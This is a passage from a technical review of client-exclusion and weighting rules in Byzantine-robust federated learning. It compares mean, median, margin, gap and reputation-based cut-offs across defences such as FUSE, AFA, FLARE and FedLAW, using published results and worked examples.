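Li and colleagues also ran their detector with only honest clients. They report "negligible performance loss" compared with federated averaging, but give neither the accuracy nor the number of clients dropped. Their rule excludes every client with an above-average error, so it must have dropped some clients in every round and may well have dropped close to half.

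This result is plausible because the clients' data overlapped a great deal. The MNIST images were sorted by digit and cut into 200 blocks, and each of 100 clients received two blocks, so each digit appeared on about 20 clients. If the server drops a random half of the clients, the chance that a particular digit disappears from the round is less than one in a million.

Excluding the same share of clients does more damage when there are fewer of them. In the RSA experiment, only two of the 20 clients held each of the ten digits. Dropping a random half of the clients would remove a given digit in 24% of rounds, so a typical round would lose two or three digits. In BRCA's most skewed CIFAR-10 setting, ten clients take part and each holds one class. If the server keeps three of them, as in the earlier example with ten honest clients, it trains on at most three of the ten classes in that round.

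Ben Ghali and colleagues essentially argue that clients with skewed data are less interchangeable, so excluding one harms the model more. They cite backdoor tests in which rival defences stopped the attack but lowered accuracy. In one MNIST test, accuracy was 92.8% without any defence, 16.8% with a defence called FLAME and 95.1% with FL-CLEANER. They attribute the lower accuracy to excluding too many honest clients. However, besides excluding clients, FLAME clips updates and adds noise to the model, so exclusion may not be the only cause. It also doesn't use a mean cut-off.

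*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what happens when a server keeps excluding clients although nobody is attacking. Its defence, also called FUSE, uses 20 trusted examples per class to check whether each update looks like a mixture of what the individual classes would produce, then removes a fixed number of suspicious clients. In each round, the server picked 10 of 100 honest clients with moderately skewed data, and four attackers joined them in attacked rounds. The server was normally set to remove four clients under attack and none otherwise. In an extra test, it was set to remove four when all ten clients were honest, a false exclusion rate of 40%.

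Accuracy changed only slightly. It fell from 82.3% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10, stayed at 93.8% on MNIST, and rose from 79.1% to 80.1% on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters. This supports Li and colleagues, at least for moderate skew. A random process or a mean cut-off would probably have chosen different clients from FUSE, so the result doesn't transfer exactly to either.

On MNIST, Sun and colleagues also varied the real number of attackers while the server continued to remove four clients. The ranges cover seven kinds of attack:

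| Attackers, alongside 10 honest clients | Honest clients dropped | Influence kept by the highest-loss fifth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 61% | 93.9% |
| 1 | 30–35% | 69–75% | 93.6–94.0% |
| 2 | 20–31% | 73–85% | 93.3–94.0% |
| 3 | 10–20% | 84–96% | 92.9–94.0% |
| 4 | 0–17% | 84–100% | 92.4–94.0% |

The third column gives the share of total weight kept, after the exclusions, by the honest clients with the highest loss under the current global model, relative to their weight before. Dropping 40% of honest clients barely changed accuracy compared with dropping none, but it cut the influence of these high-loss clients by more than a third, so monitoring accuracy alone would barely reveal the exclusions.

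The excluded clients lost influence over the model, but it is less clear that they ended up with a worse one. In Sun and colleagues' MNIST experiment with no attackers, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients was 89.3% when the server removed nobody and 89.2% when it removed four clients per round. The difference may be small because MNIST is an easy task and clients with moderately skewed data can learn most of what they need from one another.

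A threshold that adapts to the scores excludes fewer honest clients. When Sun and colleagues removed only clients far above the median, false exclusions when there were no attackers fell from 40% to 3–6%, but the share of attackers caught also fell, from 88–97% to 71–79%.

### Which honest clients the server drops

A client's score depends on its data, which often stays the same from round to round, so the same clients may be excluded repeatedly. If exclusions were random, each client would contribute to some rounds, and over a long training run the model would still learn from everyone's data.

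Any detector that flags unusual updates risks excluding honest clients with rare classes, and the risk persists if the detector learns only from the clients it accepts, as BRCA's does.

BRCA's own-data test may exclude honest clients with noisy data. Suppose a fifth of a client's labels are wrong, spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes. Unless its model memorises the wrong labels, it can do no better than give the correct class 80% probability and split the rest evenly, for an average loss of 0.94. A client with clean, easy data can get close to zero, so the noisy client tends to get a poor verification score however honestly it trains. Excluding it may improve the global model, and the client is arguably Byzantine through malfunction if the noise comes from a broken sensor, but the exclusion is a mistake if the images are just hard to label.

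High loss can also lead to exclusion indirectly. Sun and colleagues study a form of federated learning designed to help clients for which the global model works badly. Each client multiplies its update by its current loss, which gives poorly served clients more influence but also makes their updates larger. A server that treats large updates as suspicious will therefore tend to drop the clients the method is meant to help.

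They measured this by recording how often each defence excluded the highest-loss fifth of the honest clients, meaning two of the ten in each round. The audit covered four datasets, seven attacks, five repeated runs and the first 300 rounds of training. One of the defences was H-nobs, which always removes the four longest updates when it expects four attackers. Since the number of exclusions is fixed, the share of attackers it caught also reveals how often it dropped the other honest clients:

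| Dataset | H-nobs: highest-loss fifth dropped | H-nobs: other honest clients dropped (calculated) | H-nobs: attackers dropped | FUSE: highest-loss fifth dropped | FUSE: attackers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 10% | 63% | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 36% | 11% | 61% | 1.7% | 96.1% |
| EMNIST | 24% | 11% | 66% | 0% | 99.8% |
| AGNews (news articles) | 22% | 10% | 69% | 9.7% | 85.7% |

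H-nobs dropped high-loss clients two to four times as often as other honest clients. On every dataset, it caught no attackers under at least one attack, so all four clients it excluded were among the ten honest ones. In the worst case for high-loss clients, it dropped 70% to 92% of them, depending on the dataset.

A low false exclusion rate is not enough to recommend a defence. BOBA, the third defence in the audit, dropped at most 5.6% of the high-loss clients but caught only 14% to 37% of the attackers. FUSE did well on both counts on three of the datasets. On AGNews, it dropped an average of 9.7% of the high-loss clients, but this average obscures its failure against one attack, "Little is Enough", under which it dropped 68% of them and caught none of the attackers. Under the other six attacks, it caught all the attackers and kept every high-loss client.

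High-loss clients aren't always excluded more often, either. In a separate breakdown of one complete run per dataset, FUSE dropped 1.1% of the highest-loss fifth of clients on EMNIST and 1.5% of the lower-loss half. On AGNews, it dropped 11.2% and 5.5%, respectively. The bias depends on what the score measures, and FUSE's main test measures the composition of an update rather than its length.

The audit doesn't cover BRCA or any other method with a mean cut-off. The problem is also worse with H-nobs than it would be in ordinary federated learning, because updates are multiplied by the loss. BRCA could exclude high-loss clients more directly, because one of its two measurements is the loss itself, although its test on a client's own data mainly risks excluding clients whose data is hard to learn. Sun and colleagues also reselect the highest-loss fifth of clients in every round, so their figures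 don't show whether the same clients are excluded repeatedly.

### What exclusion costs a participant

A client that BRCA excludes loses its influence on one round but still receives the next global model. The consequences are greater if the operator pays clients for their contributions or keeps a record of who was flagged. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) lists possible harms to an honest client that a defence mistakes for an attacker: damage to its reputation, lost payments, exclusion from future tasks and fewer opportunities to collaborate. Such clients may stop trusting the system and leave. If the server carries scores from round to round, one mistake can also make the next exclusion more likely.

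Taik and colleagues base this on a review of 121 papers on fairness in federated learning, but don't measure how often these harms occur. Fewer than 10% of those papers tested their methods on data from the intended application. Most divided standard datasets such as MNIST among artificial clients, which can't show how exclusion affects a hospital or a bank.

Schemes that reward clients according to their contribution have been criticised because they can penalise a client for noisy or under-represented data even though the client did nothing wrong. Some of these schemes give low contributors a worse model. In health care, the client may be a hospital, but its patients bear the consequences of a poor model. A credibility score used to calculate payments would have the same problem, because it measures how normal an update looks and how well a model fits, not how much the client's data adds.

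Exclusion can also remove a group of people from the training data. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) considers lenders that jointly train a model, where each lender may serve a different population. Its method reduces the weight of clients whose models treat groups unequally but never reduces it to zero, so every client's population remains represented. In the paper's tests, a rival method gave no weight to one lender in a Taiwanese credit dataset. But under the *Fairis* method an attacker always keeps some weight too, so the method also limits the length of each update. The paper assumes that clients report their unfairness scores honestly, and it doesn't claim to stop arbitrary Byzantine updates.

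Taik and colleagues ask designers to consider whether excluding an honest client does more harm than missing an attacker. Ben Ghali and colleagues put catching attackers first because, they argue, a single Byzantine update can destroy the global model in one round. That can happen when nothing limits the size of an update, but not every attack is so damaging. In one of Sun and colleagues' MNIST runs, the server missed 42% of the sign-flipping attackers and dropped 17% of the honest clients, yet the model reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 93.95% without an attack. A server that limits how far any one update can move the model can therefore use a more lenient cut-off.

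## Alternatives to a hard cut at the mean

Cutting at the mean excludes honest clients when nobody is attacking, and one extreme score can shift the mean far enough for other attackers to escape exclusion. The alternatives are to move the cutoff, add a margin, look for a gap in the scores, or reduce a suspected attacker's weight without excluding it.

Four made-up rounds of ten clients are enough to compare the cut-offs. The scores are reconstruction errors, so a high score is bad.

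- In the quiet round, ten honest clients have errors of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0.
- In the open attack, attackers with errors of 9, 10 and 11 take the place of the last three clients.
- In the masked attack, the attackers' errors are 9, 10 and 1,000.
- In the rare-class round, all ten clients are honest. Seven have errors from 1.00 to 1.12 in equal steps, and three that hold a rare class have an error of 2.

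A cut at the mean drops five honest clients in the quiet round and classifies everyone correctly in the open attack. In the masked attack the mean is 103, so the server keeps the attackers that scored 9 and 10. In the rare-class round the mean is 1.34, and the server drops all three clients with the rare class.

### The median

The median resists extreme scores as long as more than half of the round's clients are honest. Changing the highest error from 11 to 1,000 doesn't affect the middle of the list, so the median is 1.95 in both attacks. With the median as the cutoff, the server drops all three attackers each time, but also the honest clients at 2.1 and 2.5.

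Those two have to go because a cut at the median always drops about half of the clients. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clients are attackers, and they all score worse than every honest client, the false exclusion rate is

$$\frac{\tfrac12-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

A cut at the median excludes half of the clients in each round. If attackers score lowest, the share of honest clients excluded is 50% without attackers, 38% when attackers make up a fifth of the round, and 17% when they make up two fifths. It reaches zero only when half of the clients are attackers, which is also where the median stops being reliable.

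A median cut depends only on the order of the scores, so BRCA's exponential conversion wouldn't change which clients pass on a single test. In the earlier example of ten honest clients with losses from 0.5 to 1.4, a median cut would keep five clients where BRCA keeps three. Their weights would still be very uneven, with the best client holding 52% of the total.

### A margin above the mean

FedNIA, the defence that feeds random noise to each client's model, excludes a client only if its error is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the round's mean. Hallaji and colleagues considered values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 and chose 2. If honest errors followed a normal distribution, this cut would drop 2.3% of a large group, compared with 50% for a cut at the mean. If they followed an exponential distribution, it would drop 5% instead of 37%. In the quiet round the cut-off is 3.3, so all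 ten clients stay.

Hallaji and colleagues justify the form of the threshold with Cantelli's inequality. For any set of values, at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda^2}$$

of them can be $\lambda$ or more standard deviations above the mean. With $\lambda=2$ that is one fifth. The bound limits false exclusions, but it limits the number of attackers the server can catch just as strictly. In the open attack, where three of the ten clients are attackers, the cut-off is 11.9 and all three pass.

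FedNIA's tests reach this limit, with 50 clients of which 2% to 20% are attackers. The server excludes only clients whose error is strictly above the threshold, so it can exclude at most nine of the 50. When ten are attackers, the server keeps at least one attacker's update in every round, however bad that update looks. Hallaji and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and the attacks' success rate, and FedNIA performed fairly well on both. Perhaps a few poisoned updates among forty honest ones do limited harm in those tests.

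A wider margin can make the rule useless in a small round. Under Chamness and Traylor's limit, one outlier among ten values is at most 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. This assumes the standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of the squared distances by nine; dividing by ten raises the limit to exactly 3. A rule that excludes clients more than three standard deviations from the mean can therefore never exclude anyone from a round of ten, however large one client's error is.

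### A margin around the median

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, measure the margin from the median instead. Their method, Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), filters the clients in repeated passes:

1. The server averages the models of all the clients still in the round, weighting them by dataset size and past reliability.
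2. It calculates the cosine similarity between each client's model and this average.
3. It finds the mean, median and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities.
4. If the mean is below the median, it drops clients whose similarity is below the median minus $\xi\sigma$. Otherwise it drops those above the median plus $\xi\sigma$.
5. It increases $\xi$ and starts again with the remaining clients, until a pass drops nobody.

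In the experiments $\xi$ starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 after each pass.

The filter can drop a client for being too similar to the average because a large enough update pulls the average towards itself. In the earlier example with four honest clients near 1 and an attacker at −10, the attacker's similarity to the average is 1 and the honest clients' is −1. The mean similarity, −0.6, is above the median of −1, so the server checks for similarities that are too high. With $\sigma=0.8$, the cut-off is 0.6, and only the attacker is above it. On the next pass, the average is 1.05, all four remaining similarities are 1, and the filter stops.

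These steps follow the pseudocode. The paper's running text reverses one inequality, which in this example would drop the four honest clients and keep the attacker.

AFA assumes that most of the selected clients are honest and that the attackers' scores are on the same side of the median as the mean. When both hold, measuring the margin from the median helps a good deal. If all the honest clients have one score and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attackers have another, a distance $a$ away, the standard deviation $\sigma$ is $a\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$, which is less than $a/2$ for any minority of attackers. A margin of $2\sigma$ is then smaller than $a$, so the first pass removes all the attackers. In practice honest clients' scores vary, and with 30% attackers the margin is already $0.92a$, which leaves little room for that variation.

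Later passes are weaker because the margin grows. In the same idealised case, a margin of $2.5\sigma$ catches only groups smaller than 20% of the remaining clients, and $3\sigma$ only those smaller than about 13%. Muñoz-González and colleagues widen the margin to limit false exclusions, but this can let masked attackers through. If a server applied the same procedure to reconstruction errors in the masked attack, the first pass would remove the client with an error of 1,000. The cut-off on the second pass would be 10.06, so the attackers with errors of 9 and 10 would narrowly stay in. If the margin had stayed at $2\sigma$, the cut-off would be 8.4 and the server would remove both.

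Muñoz-González and colleagues tested AFA with 30% bad clients. On three of the four datasets, AFA eventually blocked every bad client. On the fourth, CIFAR-10, it blocked all the clients that sent random noise and at least 90% of those that trained on false labels. But it blocked only 20% of the clients with noisy images when there were ten clients in total, and 2.7% when there were 100.

Keeping the noisy clients may not have been a mistake. With ten clients, AFA's test error was 31.6% with noisy clients and 31.9% without them, and plain averaging did slightly better in both cases. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks might still work. They divided each dataset equally and at random among the clients, so the results don't show how AFA handles label skew.

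AFA is fast for a median-based method because it takes the median of one number per client rather than of every weight in the model. It took 0.35 seconds to aggregate 100 clients' updates, compared with 3.68 seconds for the coordinate-wise median and 0.03 for plain averaging.

A server can also keep extreme errors from widening the margin by replacing the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. In the masked attack, this median distance is 0.7. A cut-off three times that distance above the median is 4.05, so the server drops all three attackers and no honest clients. Raising the highest error to a million would not change the cut-off. In the rare-class round, however, the median distance is only 0.06 and the cut-off is 1.27, so the server drops the three honest clients with the rare class.

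### A gap in the scores

Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025), in *FL-CLEANER*, don't measure distance from a centre at all. The server sorts the clients by reconstruction error and accepts the one with the lowest. It then accepts the next client if its error is no more than $\delta$ above that of the last accepted client, and so on. At the first larger jump it stops and excludes everyone who is left. The largest permitted jump is 0.3 of the round's range:

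$$\delta = 0.3\,\big(\max_i \mathrm{Err}_i - \min_i \mathrm{Err}_i\big)$$

The rule assumes that attackers' errors are of a higher order of magnitude than honest clients' errors, and that there is no large gap between honest errors. Ben Ghali and colleagues expect this because a well-trained autoencoder reconstructs honest models with only a small error, while its output for an unfamiliar model is more or less arbitrary. They illustrate the gap with a histogram from a sign-flipping attack on MNIST.

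In the open attack the range is 10, so $\delta=3$. The server accepts the seven honest clients one after another, reaches a jump of 6.5 (from 2.5 to 9), and excludes the three attackers. In the quiet round the range is 2, so $\delta=0.6$. The largest jump is 0.4, so the server keeps all ten clients, whereas a cut at the mean would drop five. The server does not have to exclude anyone, which helps explain why FL-CLEANER dropped less than 1% of honest clients in tests without attackers.

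One extreme error defeats the rule by stretching the range. In the masked attack, $\delta$ is about 300, so the jump from 2.5 to 9 no longer counts as a gap, and the server excludes only the client at 1,000. Masking is easier under this rule than with a cut at the mean. To protect attackers at 9 and 10, the third attacker needs an error of only about 23, rather than about 70.

An unusually low error can do even more damage. Suppose nine honest clients have errors between 2 and 3, and an attacker has an error of 1.5. The range is 1.5 and $\delta$ is 0.45. The server accepts the attacker first, then excludes all nine honest clients because the next client is at least 0.5 away.

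The rule also needs a fairly large number of clients. The gaps between the sorted errors add up to the range, so with four clients at least one of the three gaps is a third of the range or more, and the server always excludes somebody unless all the errors are equal. If ten honest errors are drawn uniformly at random from an interval, a gap larger than $\delta$ appears in about half of all rounds, and the server excludes every client above it. This would almost never happen with 50 clients, as in the FL-CLEANER tests, but BRCA's CIFAR-10 experiments have only ten clients per round.

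*KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) looks for a gap in a smoothed distribution of clients' trust scores. Each score is between 0 and 1 and depends on how consistent the client's updates are over time. The server replaces each score with a small bell-shaped curve and adds up the curves. The resulting line has peaks where many clients have similar scores and valleys where there are few clients. The server keeps the clients whose scores are above the last valley.

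This rule doesn't exclude a fixed percentage of clients or require the number of attackers. It assumes that all honest clients fall in the top group, so if they form two groups, the server drops the lower one. Without an attack, KeTS reached 83.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 83.8% for plain averaging, so any false exclusions did little harm there. But a client that trains on false labels in every round is consistent, and Gangwal and colleagues say that KeTS would treat it as honest. They suggest adding a median or trimmed mean to deal with such clients.

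The next table applies each cut-off to the four rounds. For AFA it uses the repeated filter on the errors themselves.

| Cut-off | Quiet round | Open attack | Masked attack | Rare-class round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 honest dropped | Correct | 2 attackers missed | 3 honest dropped |
| Median | 5 honest dropped | 2 honest dropped | 2 honest dropped | 5 honest dropped |
| Mean plus 2σ | Correct | 3 attackers missed | 2 attackers missed | Correct |
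| AFA's filter | Correct | Correct | 2 attackers missed | 3 honest dropped |
| Median plus 3 typical distances | Correct | Correct | Correct | 3 honest dropped |
| Gap of 0.3 of the range | Correct | Correct | 2 attackers missed | 3 honest dropped |

None of the cut-offs gets all four rounds right. The open attack and the rare-class round both contain a group of seven clients and a separate group of three with higher errors. A rule that uses only the relative positions of the errors can hardly exclude the three attackers in the open attack and also keep the three honest clients in the rare-class round. The server would need other information, such as an estimate of how large an honest client's error can be in absolute terms.

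### Reduced weights in FLARE

If the server can't tell what a suspicious client is, it could keep the client at a lower weight. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, build a defence around this idea. Each client gets three scores:

- The consistency score is high when the client's update points in the same direction as its own past updates.
- The anomaly score is 1 if the update is close to the round's mean, and falls exponentially once the distance exceeds 2.5. The server measures this distance after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.
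- The behaviour score rewards clients that take part often and respond in a steady time.

The server combines the scores into a reputation $R$ with weights that change from round to round. It gives more influence to scores that vary widely between clients and that separate previously suspicious clients from the rest. It then compares $R$ with a threshold $\Theta$:

$$\text{weight} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \ge \Theta\\ R/\Theta & \text{if } \Theta/2 \le R < \Theta\\ 0 & \text{if } R < \Theta/2\end{cases}$$

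With a threshold of 0.5, clients with reputations of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 get weights of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. The scheme still contains a hard cut, because a client at 0.25 gets half weight and one at 0.24 gets nothing. FLARE's pseudocode differs from this description. It excludes the same clients but weights the others by $R$, so the four clients get 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If their datasets are the same size, the suspicious client at 0.4 supplies 29% of the new update under the tiered weights and 21% under the pseudocode.

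FLARE relies on harmful clients doing badly on enough of the scores. Like BRCA's weighted sum, its reputation score lets a good result make up for a bad one. An honest client with rare data can therefore offset a low anomaly score by being consistent and reliable, but an attacker can do the same by pushing in the same harmful direction every round and always answering on time.

The anomaly score also has problems. The distance as printed is typically around $\sqrt p$ for a model with $p$ weights, or about 3,300 for the CIFAR-10 model with its 11.2 million weights, so practically every client would score zero. The implementation presumably divides by the number of weights first. If it also takes the standard deviations from the ten clients in the round, the distance can't exceed 3, because no value among ten can be more than three standard deviations from their mean. Two identical attackers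 could reach at most 2, and both would get a perfect anomaly score.

The threshold also changes. It starts at 0.5, rises as the model converges and falls by half the share of suspicious clients. Younesi and colleagues lower it during attacks to avoid excluding too many clients. If three of ten clients are suspicious early in training, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.35, and the client at 0.4 goes from reduced to full weight. A few attackers that accept exclusion can therefore lower the threshold for the others.

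To measure what each part contributes, Younesi and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attackers send random noise:

| Version | 5% attackers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLARE | 92.2% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Without soft exclusion | 83.5% | 82.4% | 79.9% | 76.7% |
| Without multi-dimensional scoring | 85.8% | 83.0% | 80.6% | 77.6% |
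| Without privacy noise | 90.4% | 88.6% | 85.9% | 83.3% |

Removing soft exclusion caused the largest drop, 8.4 percentage points with 30% attackers. The drop was about as large with 5% attackers, so it doesn't seem to come mainly from how the server treats attackers. More likely, the hard cut discarded updates from honest clients.

The last row is a reason for caution, because removing the privacy noise lowered accuracy by about two points at every level of attack. FLARE's clients add this random noise to their updates, and it should make both learning and detection harder, so removing it should have raised accuracy. Younesi and colleagues take the drop to mean that privacy and robustness are compatible. It could also mean that they tuned the settings for the full system and didn't retune them for the reduced versions, which would make every part look useful. They also don't say which hard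 rule replaced soft exclusion, and a cut at $\Theta$ would drop many more clients than one at $\Theta/2$. The 8.4-point difference is too large to dismiss, but it may overstate the benefit of soft exclusion. FLARE also does much worse on CIFAR-10 against attackers that imitate honest updates.

### Learning the weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the clients' weights as something to optimise along with the model. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the model $\theta$ and weights $w_i$ that minimise

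$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i f_i(\theta),$$

where $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss. The weights must add up to 1, no weight may exceed a cap $t$, and at most $s$ clients may have any weight. Without the cap, the server could minimise the sum for a given model by putting all the weight on the client with the lowest loss.

The number $s$ is a fixed limit on how many clients the server can keep. With ten clients and $s=7$, the server always excludes at least three. If each client's weight is capped at $t=1/7$, the other seven must have equal weights, and the method becomes ordinary hard exclusion. If $t=0.2$, the weights can differ, and as few as five clients could hold all the weight.

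Each round of weight learning has two exchanges between the server and the clients:

1. The clients send their gradients $g_i$, the directions in which their losses rise fastest, for the current model.
2. The server takes a trial step with the current weights and sends out the resulting model.
3. The clients report their loss $\tilde f_i$ and gradient $\tilde g_i$ for the trial model.
4. The server calculates a new value for each client,

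$$h_i = w_i + \alpha\beta\Big\langle g_i,\ \sum_j w_j\tilde g_j\Big\rangle - \beta \tilde f_i,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes.

5. It keeps the $s$ largest values, sets the rest to zero and adjusts the survivors to satisfy the cap and add up to 1. It then takes the real step with these weights and the original gradients.

A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the weighted group's gradient after the trial step, and loses weight if its loss is high. For example, with $s=3$ and $t=0.5$, if four clients have values of 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and −0.10, the server drops the last one and subtracts 0.017 from each of the others, giving them weights of 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233.

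Using gradients as well as losses to set client weights helps against an attacker that reverses its gradient but reports a normal loss. Parsa and colleagues found that a version of FedLAW that updates the weights from losses alone took longer than FedLAW itself to suppress such attackers. They also suggest discarding suspiciously low losses with a test based on the median, since clients report their own losses.

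The case for FedLAW's unequal weights is that the clients left after filtering may hold too much of some classes and too little of others, which equal weights can't correct. FedLAW may not correct this either, because its formula takes weight away from clients with high losses, and under label skew these may be the clients with the scarce classes. FedLAW often beat other defences. In a label-flipping test on CIFAR-10 with 40% attackers, it beat the next best by 8.3 percentage points. But those defences also choose different clients, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of unequal weights.

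If the budget makes the server exclude exactly as many clients as there are attackers, the server drops one honest client for every attacker it misses. In an MNIST test with strong label skew and 30% attackers sending reversed gradients, FedLAW's precision and recall were both 0.83, so it missed 17% of the attackers and dropped 7% of the honest clients.

Filtering can be worse than no defence. FedLAW was less accurate than plain averaging against the "Little is Enough" attack on CIFAR-10, at all four attack levels and under both moderate and strong skew. With strong skew and 40% attackers, its accuracy was 28.3%, compared with 33.0% for plain averaging. This is possibly because the server removed honest clients, which left the attackers with a larger share. If the server drops four of the six honest clients in a round with four attackers, the attackers' share rises from 40% to 67%.

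Parsa and colleagues stop updating the weights after the first 20 rounds to save communication, assuming that attacks begin early. A client that behaves well for 20 rounds and then attacks would keep its weight unless the server updates the weights again later, which requires more communication.

### Hard or soft exclusion

Younesi and colleagues want to keep some of the useful information in a doubtful update, especially when the client may be honest and hold rare data. Ben Ghali and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and leave defences that tolerate some attackers out of their backdoor comparison. Gangwal and colleagues also prefer to select clients first and then weight them by dataset size, because they argue that weighting by trust discards the information in dataset sizes and risks more false positives.

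Down-weighting suspect clients reduces their influence by the same amount whether they are honest or malicious. Suppose seven trusted clients each have a weight of 1 and three suspects each have a weight of 0.5. The suspects supply 18% of the new model, compared with 30% at full weight and nothing under hard exclusion. The server keeps more than half of their influence if they are honest, but if they are attackers, 18% of the new model comes from poisoned updates.

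A simple calculation shows when a reduced weight is the better choice. Nine clients send 0 and a suspect sends 10. If the suspect is honest, the right average is 1, and if it is an attacker, the right average is 0. Let $p$ be the probability that it is honest, and let $x$ be the average the server settles on. The expected squared error is

$$p\,(1-x)^2 + (1-p)\,x^2,$$

which is smallest at $x=p$. The server should scale the suspect's influence by the probability that it is honest. At $p=0.5$ this gives an expected error of 0.25, while keeping or dropping the suspect outright gives 0.5. At $p=0.9$ the error is 0.09, hardly better than the 0.10 from simply keeping it. Soft exclusion is worthwhile mainly when the server is really unsure.

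The calculation depends on two conditions that a real server may not meet, one of which is a limit on the size of updates. Without that limit, an attacker can offset a halved weight by doubling its update, so FLARE first shortens long updates to the round's median length.

The other condition is that the score fairly estimates the probability that the client is honest. None of these defences checks this, and BRCA's credibility scores can't be such estimates, because they always add up to 1 across the clients in a round, however many are honest. An attacker also has some control over its own score. If it can make itself look 90% likely to be honest, it gets 90% of its normal influence under soft exclusion and all of it under a hard cut. The honest client with rare data can't adjust its score this way. If it looks 40% likely to be honest in every round, a hard cut at 50% excludes it from all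 of training, while soft exclusion lets it contribute at reduced weight each time.

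## Scores that carry over from round to round

BRCA scores every client afresh in each round. The server keeps no record of which clients it excluded, so a client that failed the last fifty rounds faces the same test in the next one as a client that passed them all. Earlier decisions still influence later scores indirectly, because the autoencoder and global model carry over. Other defences keep a reputation for each client, which usually affects how much weight its update gets.

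### Why one round is weak evidence

An honest client's credibility score changes from round to round even when its data stays the same. Local training uses the examples in random order, some systems add noise to the updates for privacy, and the score depends on which other clients the server selected for that round. This variation tends to average out over many rounds.

Suppose a detector flags an honest client in 20% of rounds and an attacker in 60%, independently in each round. A server that acts on a single round wrongly excludes 20% of the honest clients and misses 40% of the attackers. If it instead waits 20 rounds and excludes clients with at least eight flags, it wrongly excludes 3% of the honest clients and misses 2% of the attackers.

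Sheikhi and colleagues use memory in this way, to distinguish an honest client with an occasional odd update from a persistent attacker. A client's reputation $r$ is a moving average of $\phi$, the soft-exclusion weight of its update in each round,

$$r^{t+1} = \rho\, r^{t} + (1-\rho)\,\phi^{t},$$

where $\rho$ sets how much the past counts. The final weight is the product $r\phi$, so a good record can't rescue an update that looks bad today. On a private dataset of 5G network traffic, the full method reached 98.66% accuracy. Accuracy was 84.77% with $\phi$ alone and 78.52% with the reputation alone, which reacts too slowly to stop a sudden attack.

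Some of the 14-point gain over $\phi$ alone may come from a harsher penalty on low scores rather than from memory. If a client's $\phi$ is 0.5 in every round, its reputation settles at 0.5 and the product of the two is 0.25. A server with no memory could impose the same penalty by squaring $\phi$, and the three versions in the test don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of memory.

### AFA counts good and bad rounds

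AFA's filter labels each client good or bad in every round. Muñoz-González and colleagues treat the probability that a client sends a good update as unknown and model it with a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, which has mean $a/(a+b)$ and becomes narrower as $a$ and $b$ grow. Each good label adds 1 to $a$, and each bad label adds 1 to $b$.

The server multiplies the client's dataset size by the mean of the client's Beta distribution. If a client starts at Beta(3, 3) and gets eight good verdicts and two bad ones, it reaches Beta(11, 5). The mean is then 0.69, so 1,000 examples count as about 690. This weighting matters only in rounds where the client passes the filter, because the server excludes it from the others.

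The server blocks a client for the rest of training once the probability that its updates are mostly bad is high enough:

$$\Pr(\text{chance of a good update} \le 0.5) > 0.95$$

For a client that starts at Beta(2, 2), this probability is 0.94 after four bad verdicts in a row and 0.96 after five, so the client is blocked after the fifth. Muñoz-González and colleagues also give five rounds as the minimum, but say that clients start from Beta(3, 3). From there, the probability is only 0.945 after five bad verdicts, and the block would come after the sixth. Their measured averages of 5.0 rounds fit Beta(2, 2). The paper gives the threshold as 0.5 in one place, which must be a slip, because a single bad verdict would then be enough to block a client.

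In seven of the eight test settings, AFA took 5.0 rounds on average to block clients that sent random noise, and in the other it took 5.2. With 30% bad clients, this saved 28.5% of the communication, since the server no longer contacts blocked clients. On MNIST with ten clients, blocking those that trained on false labels took 13.7 rounds. Five rejections in a row would have been enough to block them, so the filter must have accepted these clients several times before that.

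AFA never discounts old verdicts, so it reacts slowly when a client's behavior changes. After 50 good verdicts, a client that started at Beta(2, 2) needs about 70 bad ones in a row before the server blocks it. The filter still excludes the client's update in each of those rounds. But if the filter misses an attack, that update enters the average with nearly the full weight the client built up through its good verdicts.

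### Fed-Credit subtracts the lowest score

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Fed-Credit*, use a moving average instead of counts. After each round, the server compares every client's model with the new global model, one layer at a time, and averages the cosine similarities of the layers into a score $S_i$. At the paper's settings, the credibility $\tau_i$ then changes in two steps:

$$\tau_i \leftarrow 0.9\,\tau_i + 0.1\,S_i, \qquad \tau_i \leftarrow \tau_i - \min_j \tau_j$$

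The weight of client $i$ among $n$ clients is a mixture of an equal share and a share based on credibility:

$$w_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{n} + \alpha\,\frac{\tau_i}{\sum_j \tau_j}$$

Chen and colleagues want the server to start with equal weights and rely more on credibility as training goes on. However, with their settings, $\alpha$ is already 0.92 in round 1 and 0.993 in round 3, so the equal share soon becomes negligible.

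All honest clients start the round from the same global model, so their models remain similar to it, and an attacker's score may not be far below theirs. Subtracting the minimum score removes what all the scores have in common. But it also gives one client a credibility of zero every round, even if nobody is attacking. By round 3, the lowest-scoring of ten honest clients has a weight of 0.07%, compared with 10% under equal weighting.

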